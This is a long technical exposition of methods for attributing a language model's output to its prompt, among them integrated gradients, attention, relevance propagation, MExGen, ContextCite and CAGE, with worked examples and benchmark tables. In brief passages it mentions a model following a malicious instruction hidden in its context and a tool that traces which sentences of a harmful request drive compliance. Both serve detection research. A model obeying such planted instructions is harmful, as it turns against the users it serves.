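If an embedding has two numbers, 0.5 and −1, and their gradients are 0.8 and 0.2, the token's score is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If *f* were a linear function, replacing the embedding with zeros would lower *f* by exactly 0.2. Gradient times input therefore estimates the leave-one-out score, with a zero vector as the filler.

The estimate fails where *f* levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though lowering *x* to 0 would lower *f* from 1 to 0.

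The same thing happens with the two redundant hints from the earlier example. If *x* is the number of hints in the prompt, 2*f*(*x*) is 2 whether the prompt contains one hint or both. With both present, the gradient is 0, so each hint scores 0, as in leave-one-out.

The softmax levels off too. The gradient of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own score is *p*(1 − *p*) at temperature 1, which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. The gradient can therefore almost vanish when the model gives its answer a probability close to 1, which is a good reason to explain the score before the softmax instead of the probability.

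### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along a path. The path begins at a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real input *x*. The integrated gradient for input number *i* is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the ReLU example with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The integrated gradient is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals *f*(2) − *f*(0).

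The method's scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property known as completeness. For the redundant hints, with *f* extended in this way to values between absent and present, each hint scores 1, the same as its Shapley value. But the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, which is smaller along the entire path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

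In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points, using one gradient computation per point. The number of points doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Completeness also lets users check the approximation. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the average needs more points.

Choosing a baseline is harder. For images, a black picture is the natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding, but a row of zero vectors is not an empty prompt, and the model may still favour some answers over others. Bau Lab's course notes list padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The average embedding is the filler that did so much damage in the *OmniTrace* test. Completeness doesn't help in choosing a baseline, because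 it holds for all of them, even though the total that the scores add up to is different for each.

The path is also a problem, because the point halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "professor" doesn't correspond to any word, and the model wasn't trained on such inputs. Bau Lab describes a 2024 variant, uniform discretized integrated gradients, that bends the path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words. It did better than the straight line on sentiment and question-answering tasks, but it still needs a baseline.

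### What attention weights measure

In a Transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

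Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the output *o*ᵢ is the weighted sum of the values. The weights for each token add up to 1, so they look like scores for how influential each word is. They require no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway.

A word with a large attention weight doesn't necessarily have a large influence, because the model multiplies the weight by a value. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 and a value that would add 0.1 to the score of "B", while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would add 3. Their contributions are 0.09 and 0.3, so the word with the smaller weight contributes more than three times as much. Weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a word made the answer less probable. And after a few layers, the vector at the position of "professor" also contains information from earlier words, so the weight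 on that position doesn't measure attention to that word alone.

### The 2019 dispute

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly on recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) with an attention layer on top. Bau Lab describes three findings. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Very different sets of weights often gave the same prediction. When Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different from the originals as possible, they found ones that left the output unchanged for many tasks. If a model reaches the same verdict on a film review with its weights on "terrible" or on "the", it is hard to see why the weights on "terrible" should count as the reason.

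Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. A network learns in training how to compute its weights from the text, so the model would not have produced the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete alternative models to give similar predictions with different attention. They also found that on some datasets a model with equal weights on all words did about as well, so those datasets are poorly suited to testing attention. When they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, the original model's weights helped it more than the alternative models' weights did, which suggests that training had put information about the words into the original weights.

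In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative models with different attention exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants attention weights to give the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. But they did not accept that attention explains nothing. In their view, a prediction can have more than one explanation, and whether attention qualifies depends on what people want from an explanation.

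The concession seems more important than the defence for someone who wants to know which words produced an answer. Attention weights can contain useful information about the words without measuring each word's effect on the output. But both papers studied small models with far simpler attention than a language model has, so their experiments can't establish how well attention identifies influential words in today's language models.

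Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the mixing of words across layers. It multiplies the attention matrices together:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Suppose that in the top layer of a two-layer model, the last position puts a weight of 0.8 on position 2 and 0.2 on position 1. In the layer below, position 2 takes half its content from word 1 and half from word 2, while position 1 takes all of its content from word 1. Rollout gives word 1 a score of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and word 2 a score of 0.4, which reverses the order of the raw weights. The method usually adjusts the attention matrices for the residual connections, which carry each position's own vector past the attention layer. It still ignores the values and the feed-forward layers, where the network transforms each vector separately.

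### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes those missing parts. Researchers first developed it to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to Transformers to measure the contribution of each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer). LRP treats the model's output score as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, layer by layer, until all the relevance has reached the input.

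In an ordinary linear layer, each neuron *j* divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\,R_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to neuron *j*, and εⱼ is a small number with the same sign as the sum beside it. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 4. Without εⱼ, contributions of 3 and −2.99 would give them relevances of 3,000 and −2,990, because the contributions add up to only 0.01 and the rule divides by that sum. Adding εⱼ to the sum makes these values smaller.

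For activation functions such as ReLU, the usual rule passes the relevance on unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the stabilizer εⱼ and the biases absorb, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026). (Biases are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input.)

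Attention layers don't fit the linear rule, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. If the professor's sentence mattered because it redirected attention to the option B, CP-LRP has no way to credit it for that. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, changed the procedure as follows:

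1. Half of the relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights.
2. The weights' half passes back through the softmax, by means of a linear approximation at the current input.
3. The result is divided equally between queries and keys, and from there it continues to the tokens that produced them.

*AttnLRP* takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Software can compute it as gradient times input, using altered gradient rules for certain layers, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does for LRP. Achtibat's team reported more faithful scores than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, all released before 2025. Writing the rules for each new architecture takes work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids some of that work by applying LRP to the graph of operations that standard software already records to compute gradients.

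Relevance scores can add up to the right total even when the individual shares are wrong. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 2, 3 and 4 are multiplied to get 24 and the equal split is applied. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. The scores depend on where the brackets are, although the product is the same. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would give each number 8 in both cases, and leave-one-out would give each 24.

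You and colleagues also compared the methods on BERT, a 2018 model, using two sets of film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, especially when they treated the attention weights as constants in the middle and later layers. One possible reason is that softmax weights always sum to 1, even when no word is relevant, and AttnLRP passes relevance back through these default weights. But AttnLRP did better in tests that insert or delete several words, and leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because it gives redundant hints a score of zero. CP-LRP is therefore not necessarily the better method in general.

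### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, related to AttnLRP, that starts from the vector representing the answer. The last step of a language model compares its final internal vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a close match gives that token a high score. The method takes the answer's stored vector and pushes it backward through the network, using linear approximations of each layer. This produces one target vector for every position in the prompt. A prompt token's relevance score is the dot product of its embedding with the target vector at its position.

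The backward pass follows two kinds of route, one for the content that a layer moves (such as values) and one for the controls that set how much of it moves (queries, keys and gates). By default, each kind gets half the weight. The softmax approximation follows AttnLRP and does not fully conserve total relevance.

Jantsch and colleagues evaluate the scores with two tests. For disruption, they zero out the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. For recovery, they zero out all the other embeddings, which should leave that probability high. They repeat both tests with different numbers of tokens, summarise each test as an area under a curve, and subtract disruption from recovery to get a total score. On factual sentences (Known 1000), their method had a disruption of 5.79 and a recovery of 33.88, for a total score of 28.09. The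 table gives the total scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model.

| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

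Layer-wise Target Propagation wins on all three, though not with every model. Its margin is wide on the film reviews, where many words contribute to the verdict, but mean attention beat it there with Llama-2-7B-Chat, by 31.85 to 26.32. DePass beat it on the factual sentences with Qwen3-4B, by 20.50 to 15.83. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method most similar to Layer-wise Target Propagation, and the results come from a single run. The tests also replace missing words with zero vectors, which suits a method whose scores are dot products with the embeddings, so a different replacement might narrow the gap.

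More surprisingly, plain attention, averaged over the network, beats integrated gradients on every dataset in the table and nearly matches the best method on reading comprehension. Attention weights are probably most informative when the task is to find the passage that contains the answer. Rollout, which was meant to improve on the raw weights, does worse than random scores on the factual sentences. According to Bau Lab's notes, rollout agrees better with ablation and gradients than raw attention does, so that earlier finding may not carry over to larger models.

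### Why this token and not that one

All the methods so far explain why a token got a high score, but a user often wants to know why the model chose it over a particular alternative. Contrastive attribution therefore explains the difference between two scores, *z*ₜ − *z*ₐ, where *t* is the target token and *a* the alternative. At temperature 1, this is also the difference between their log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels out.

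Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, use the prompt "Amanda was respected by some". If the model continues with "waitresses" rather than "waitress", it does so because "some" calls for a plural. When the alternative is "picture", the deciding word is "respected", since pictures don't respect people. An ordinary attribution, which explains "waitresses" without comparing it to a specific alternative, would mix the two reasons.

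Yin and Neubig (2022) compute such explanations by taking the gradient of the score difference. The professor's sentence raised the score of B from 1 to 2 and lowered that of A from 2 to 1.5, so the difference rose by 1.5. An attribution of B's score alone would miss the half point that came from the fall in A's score. An instruction to reply with a single letter may raise both scores equally. The difference then stays the same, so the contrastive explanation assigns the instruction no influence, even though it greatly raises the probability of B.

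### Token distribution dynamics

Feng and colleagues build on this contrast with a method that needs no gradients. A language model computes a vector at every position in the prompt, though it normally uses only the last one to predict the next word. The same final step can turn each of the others into probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Token distribution dynamics reads the probabilities of the target and the alternative at each position *i* and scores a token by how much it changes the gap:

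$$r_i = p_i(t) - p_i(a), \qquad c_i = r_i - r_{i-1}$$

The first token's score is *r*₁. In "Joel complains about those", if the gap between "drivers" and "driver" is 0.01 after "about" and 0.06 after "those", then "those" scores 0.05. This forward version takes one run for the entire prompt. A backward version starts with the last token and adds the earlier ones one at a time, and a bidirectional version sums the forward and backward scores.

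The forward version is closely related to Shapley values. A language model's prediction at position *i* depends only on the words up to that point, so the gaps are the values of the prompt as its words are added from left to right. The forward version uses only this order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all possible orders. If a prompt contained two redundant hints, the forward version would therefore credit only the earlier one and the backward version only the later one.

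The forward version has another weakness on multiple-choice questions. Until the prompt reaches "Answer:", neither A nor B is a likely next word, and the gap between them is close to zero. The final "Answer:" would therefore get nearly all the credit, regardless of the professor's opinion.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on short grammatical prompts like the one about Joel. They replaced all the words with a blank token, restored them in order of importance, and measured the probability of the target relative to the alternative. On LLaMA2-7B, this probability averaged 65.51% for the bidirectional version, 59.95% for integrated gradients and 59.73% for contrastive gradient times input. In another test, they blanked the 15% of tokens that the method ranked as most responsible for toxic continuations in 1,225 prompts. The average toxicity of GPT-2's output fell from 0.49 to 0.20, compared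 with 0.24 when they used contrastive gradients to choose the tokens. Both models are older, and the 2026 comparison by Jantsch and colleagues does not include the method.

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) also use internal vectors, ranking tokens by how each one changes the model's hidden states as it processes the text. They report much better results than integrated gradients and SHAP. However, they score the methods against GPT-4.1's ranking of the words, which they checked against human rankings, so the test measures plausibility, like gSMILE's keyword test.

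### What white-box methods save and assume

For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, leave-one-out takes 2,001 forward passes. Gradient times input and AttnLRP take one forward pass and roughly one backward pass, and integrated gradients take 20 to 300 of each. On SQuAD with Llama 3.1, Jantsch and colleagues' method finished in 129 seconds, while activation patching, which overwrites parts of the network one at a time, took 5,371 seconds. Backward passes need memory to store intermediate results, which can become a problem for large models and long prompts.

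These methods rely on assumptions instead of experiments. Gradient times input assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the real embedding and zero. Integrated gradients drop that assumption but require a baseline, relevance propagation requires a rule for dividing credit at each multiplication, and attention weights ignore much of the network. A researcher can check a method's ranking with little compute by removing the top few words and seeing how the output changes.

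With a reasoning model, software that computes the gradient of the final "B" also normally treats the chain of thought as fixed text, because sampling a token is a discrete choice with no ordinary gradient. The gradient therefore leaves out any influence the professor's sentence had on the answer through the reasoning.

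## Attributing a long generated answer to its prompt

The temple-mound question has a one-letter answer, but people also ask models for summaries, explanations and advice that run to hundreds of tokens. These longer answers have no single token to explain. Each token also depends on the tokens the model wrote before it, so a word in the prompt can influence the last sentence of an answer by changing the first.

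### Turning an answer into a number

Attribution methods need a number that changes when part of the prompt is missing. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that turns an answer into such a number a scalarizer. If the model gives log-probabilities, their scalarizer is the average log-probability per token of the original answer *y*, given the changed prompt *x*′:

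$$S(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x', y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

As in leave-one-out, the software supplies the original answer.

A score for the whole answer can hide how the prompt affects the part a reader cares about. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and deleting the prompt sentence that gives a drug dose lowers the log-probability of only one token, the dose, by 3. The average log-probability then falls by 0.03. If deleting an instruction about tone lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05, the instruction ranks above the sentence that gives the dose.

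When a model returns only text, the scalarizer has to compare the new answer with the original, as gSMILE and TokenSHAP do. It can use the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings, or entailment, where a separate classifier estimates the probability that one text follows from the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this kind of comparison with a passage about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". When "and raised" is removed from the passage, the model answers "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4 in their illustration. When the whole sentence is removed, the model answers that the information is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

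Each comparison misses some changes in meaning. Embeddings of "the drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" are usually close together, because the sentences share a topic and most of their words. Entailment catches the negation but depends on direction. "She was born in Houston" follows from the original answer, so a classifier that only checks this direction would detect no loss, and "raised" would seem to have no influence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include the reverse direction as an option. They also found that some text-only scalarizers give explanations close to those based on log-probabilities, which helps people studying commercial models that don't expose log-probabilities.

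### From passages to phrases

Long answers often come with long prompts, such as a news article to summarise. MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose, saves model calls by going from large pieces to small ones:

1. Split the prompt into paragraphs or sentences, and set aside parts that nobody wants explained, such as a fixed template.
2. Score each piece by removing pieces and applying the scalarizer to the result.
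3. Split the highest-scoring pieces into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and score again.

For step 2, MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two variants of LIME and Shapley values that need less computation. C-LIME fits a weighted line, as LIME does, but uses only about 5 or 10 changed prompts per piece and removes only a few pieces at a time. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a piece over different subsets of its neighbours.

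For an article of 100 sentences with 20 words each, scoring all 2,000 words takes 10,000 calls if each piece of text needs five prompts. Scoring the 100 sentences instead takes 500 calls. If the user then splits the three highest-scoring sentences into their 60 words and scores these together with the other 97 sentences, that takes another 785 calls, for a total of 1,285.

The saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. If an article states the same fact in its first and last paragraphs, both leave-one-out and L-SHAP can miss the two sentences that state it, as with the redundant hints, and MExGen would then split neither.

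In a 2024 version of the work, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about short passages. They used DistilBart, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-Large, all small or old by current standards. They compared MExGen with the SHAP library's method for text and Captum's version of LIME, both of which made at least as many model calls. When the researchers removed parts of the prompt in order of their scores, the parts MExGen ranked highest were more often the ones that mattered most to the output. Captum's LIME scored the same sentences and phrases as MExGen, so a worse way of dividing the text can't explain its weaker results.

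The 2025 paper also compares MExGen with models' own explanations, in which a model ranks the parts of its context by importance. MExGen's rankings were more faithful, even compared with those of DeepSeek-V3, a large model from late 2024. This is not very surprising, because MExGen chooses its top parts by deleting text and measuring the effect, and the rankings are scored the same way. The model has to predict the effect of a deletion without testing it. But a chatbot has to make the same kind of prediction when a user asks which part of a document it relied on.

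A human evaluation agreed with the automated one overall, but participants perceived some scalarizers and attribution methods as more faithful than others that had looked equivalent in the automated tests. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, those differences are evidence of plausibility.

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that includes MExGen. The toolkit also contains CELL, which searches for small edits to a prompt that change the response in a chosen way, for example so that it contradicts the original. A third method, Token Highlighter, needs gradients. It can explain an answer the model never gave, such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" in reply to a harmful request, and so identify the sentences in the request that most affect whether the model complies. Its score is the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative, so it can't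 show whether a sentence makes compliance more or less likely.

All these methods query the model again for every explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small network on a model's past prompts and responses. The network learns which prompt sentences go with which response sentences and then needs no further calls to the model. In 64% of cases, the prompt sentence it ranked first for GPT-4o mini's answers was among those that GPT-4o mini itself rated highest. The researchers call the method observational, not causal. A prompt sentence can fit a response very well without affecting it.

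### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of the context that caused a model to make a statement. Chatbots that cite sources produce citations that support a statement, but the cited source may not be what led the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no source supports it. When a model answers from what it learned in training, the method should give every sentence of the context a low score.

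ContextCite fits a line to random deletions, much like LIME, with the sentences of the context as the pieces. Each changed context keeps a random half of the sentences on average. Let *v*ⱼ be the list of ones and zeros that marks which sentences context *j* keeps, and *p*ⱼ the probability of the original response given that context. ContextCite finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

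$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(w^\top v_j + b - \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weights are the attribution scores. The linear model predicts the logit, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of the probability *p*, because a linear model of *p* can predict impossible values. For example, if each of two sentences adds 0.6 to the probability, the model predicts 1.2 for both together. A long response has a tiny probability, so its logit is almost the same as its log-probability.

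The last term, the LASSO penalty, adds to the loss for every weight that isn't zero, so sentences that barely improve the fit get a weight of exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and ContextCite uses 32 runs. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of 98 weights could match the 32 results perfectly. The penalty leads to a fit in which two sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The method assumes that few sentences matter, which was usually true for the summaries and answers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined.

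The researchers tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two models from 2024. With only 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and semantic similarity. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. Finding one instruction that determines the whole response is probably easier than identifying several sentences that each contribute a little.

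ContextCite can also explain a single sentence of the response, which solves the problem of the buried drug dose. It scores the probability of that sentence given the context, the question and the earlier part of the response, which stays fixed while the context changes. Suppose the professor's sentence leads the model to write that the builders were the Hohokam and then conclude that the answer is B. Deleting the professor's sentence hardly changes the probability of "B", because "Hohokam" is still in the response. The professor's sentence therefore gets a score near zero for the conclusion, even though it led the model there.

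### Following influence through the model's own words

One version of *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes integrated gradients for several tokens of the answer, removes the share that belongs to earlier generated tokens, rescales the rest, and averages the results. In one example, the model continues the prompt "info about US basketball team" with "referred to as Team USA". In the attribution for "to", the prompt word "info" has a score of 0.16 and the generated word "referred" has 0.14. Removing "referred" and rescaling raises the score of "info" to 0.19. Dong and colleagues report that participants in a user study found the explanations reasonable and accurate in more than 80% of cases, which is again evidence of plausibility. Their sentiment test, on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, asked for one-word answers, so it could not show how rescaling affects attributions for a long answer.

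Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keep the generated tokens and trace where they came from. Their method, CAGE, works on top of any attribution method that can explain one token:

1. Score the influence of all earlier tokens, in the prompt and in the answer, on each generated token.
2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each generated token's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1.
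3. Treat the results as the strengths of links in a graph. Multiply the strengths along each path from a prompt token to the token of interest, and add up the paths.

Suppose the final token is "B". Of its attribution, 0.9 goes to a generated token *g*, "Hohokam", and 0.1 goes to *p*₁, the list of options in the prompt. Of the attribution for "Hohokam", 0.2 goes to the list and 0.8 goes to *p*₂, the professor's sentence.

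| Token | From *p*₁ | From *p*₂ | From *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Final token | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The list of options has two paths to the final token, one direct and one through *g*, so its total influence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The professor's sentence has only the path through *g*, so its total is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The two totals add up to 1. Direct attribution gives the professor's sentence a score of 0. PromptExp's rescaling, applied to the final token alone, would give the list a score of 1. Averaged over both generated tokens, it would give the list 0.6 and the professor's sentence 0.4, which is still the wrong order if the path sum is right.

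For a longer text, let *A* be the matrix of link strengths, with one row for each token being influenced. Then *A*² contains the sums over all paths with two links, *A*³ those with three, and so on. The total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Influence only runs forward in the text, so no path is longer than the text and the sum is finite. The expensive part is step 1. In practice Walker and Ewetz work with sentences instead of tokens, which makes the matrix much smaller.

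### How much the paths add

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using three datasets. In Facts, the model copies some of the facts in its prompt. Math contains word problems padded with the line "Unrelated sentence." MorehopQA contains questions that need several steps, such as counting the letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

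On Math, they measured coverage, the fraction of a problem's real sentences that get between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE beat direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Underlying method | Direct | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 |
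| Deletion, change in the whole next-token distribution | 0.441 | 0.502 |
| Replacement with plausible text (ReAGent) | 0.309 | 0.472 |
| Deletion, fall in log-probability | 0.262 | 0.437 |

The paths help the perturbation methods most and do little for gradients on this model. But coverage is higher when attribution is spread evenly over the sentences a person would need to solve the problem. If the model ignored one of those sentences or relied mostly on one number, a faithful explanation would score badly.

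Deletion tests are better evidence because they measure how the output changes when the top-ranked sentences are removed. CAGE won all 120 of these comparisons, with average gains of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. Some wins were tiny. On Facts with Qwen 3 8B, for example, one score improved from 0.185 to 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. The gains are therefore very consistent but typically modest, and much smaller than the 40% in the paper's abstract.

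Tracing paths also helps in conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) explains a chatbot's message in terms of earlier messages, then explains those in terms of still earlier ones. When the true source was two steps back, direct attribution gave it a score above zero less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 50% for the recursive method. Recursion also helped a scorer that only compares the meanings of messages, without using the model's internals. On one dataset, it raised the share of sources found from 58.5% to 80.7%. Part of the benefit must therefore come from the structure of conversations rather than the model's computation.

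### What multiplying the scores assumes

Dividing by the total hides how strong the influence was. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ have raw scores of 2 and 8 for "Hohokam", their shares are 0.2 and 0.8. The shares would be the same if the raw scores were 0.02 and 0.08 because the model would have written "Hohokam" almost regardless of the prompt. CAGE would still give the professor 0.72. Unlike ContextCite, it can't show that the prompt had little influence on the answer.

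Setting negative scores to zero removes influences that worked against the answer. An instruction to disregard other people's opinions might have made "Hohokam" less probable without preventing it, and CAGE gives that instruction no score. Walker and Ewetz say both steps are needed for stability, because negative numbers would flip signs along a path and large ones would grow out of control. In a test on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B, removing the normalisation clearly hurt the version based on deletions. But leaving out the division very slightly improved the scores of the version based on attention and gradients, so the paper's claim that this is consistently harmful is a bit too strong.

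The multiplication seems the most doubtful step. It assumes that whatever influenced a generated token also influenced, in the same proportion, everything that depended on that token. Suppose the question about John's apples comes with an instruction to answer in French. The instruction affects nearly every word of the reasoning, so the multiplication can give it a large share of the credit for the final "3", even though the answer would be 3 in any language. This happens because the instruction influenced the wording of a reasoning step from which the answer needed only the number. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the graph is an abstraction and not a description of the model's internal computation.

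These assumptions matter most for reasoning models, where nearly all of the prompt's influence on the final answer may pass through thousands of reasoning tokens. A path sum then depends on many multiplications in a row. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sums paths in a similar way for models that reason about images, and also scores the reasoning tokens along those paths. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead fits linear equations for how the log-probability of each reasoning step depends on the steps before it, so it relies on linearity as CAGE does. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, its scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives. The first and last steps seemed to have special influence, and models may refer back to the prompt in the middle and later stages.

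All of these graphs describe a single chain of thought, so they leave out the chains the model might have written without the professor's sentence. Running the model many times with and without the sentence covers those chains too, but the counts mix direct and indirect influence. To separate the two, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as studies of causal mediation do.

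## Testing whether attribution scores are right

The two redundant hints each scored 0 under leave-one-out and 1 under the Shapley value. Researchers usually have no answer key to show which score is right, because they don't already know how much each word contributed to the language model's answer.

Researchers can partly check attribution scores by planting a known cause in the prompt. ContextCite hid a malicious instruction in the context, and when the model followed it, the sentence containing that instruction should have ranked first. The correct scores for the other sentences were still unknown, and most prompts contain no planted cause to check against.

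Even when the model's formula is known, people can disagree about which attribution scores are right. Suppose a model estimates a patient's weight by subtracting the weight of the clothes from the reading on the scale, and heavy and light people wear equally heavy clothes. Clothing weight then has no statistical association with body weight, but the model's output depends on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* considers it a failing for a method to give credit to such a variable, and lists Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that do. For a user who wants to know what produced the output, the credit seems correct, because a higher clothing weight with the same scale reading would have changed the estimate.

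### Removing the top words or keeping only them

Without an answer key, researchers check what the scores imply. If the highest-scoring words produced the answer, it should become less probable without them and stay probable when they are all that is left. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the original answer given the prompt *x*, and let *x*ₖ be the *k* words with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

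$$\text{comp}_k = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } x_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = p(x) - p(x_k)$$

High comprehensiveness is good, and so, despite the name, is low sufficiency, because it means that the top words nearly suffice by themselves. Some papers reverse the signs. Jay DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced both measures in 2020, averaged each over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

Deletion and insertion curves test the whole ranking of words. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes words from the highest score to the lowest and plots the answer's probability after each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts with an empty prompt and adds the words in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The disruption and recovery scores that Jantsch and colleagues used are areas under such curves.

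The example with two hints and a third word shows how these tests can conflict. Answer B has probability 0.61 with the full prompt, 0.37 with one or both hints but not word 3, 0.08 with word 3 alone, and 0.05 with none of them. Leave-one-out ranks word 3 first, with the two hints tied behind it. The Shapley value ranks both hints above word 3.

| Test | Leave-one-out ranking | Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|
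| Comprehensiveness, top 1 (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, top 2 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Sufficiency, top 1 (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Sufficiency, top 2 | 0 | 0.24 |

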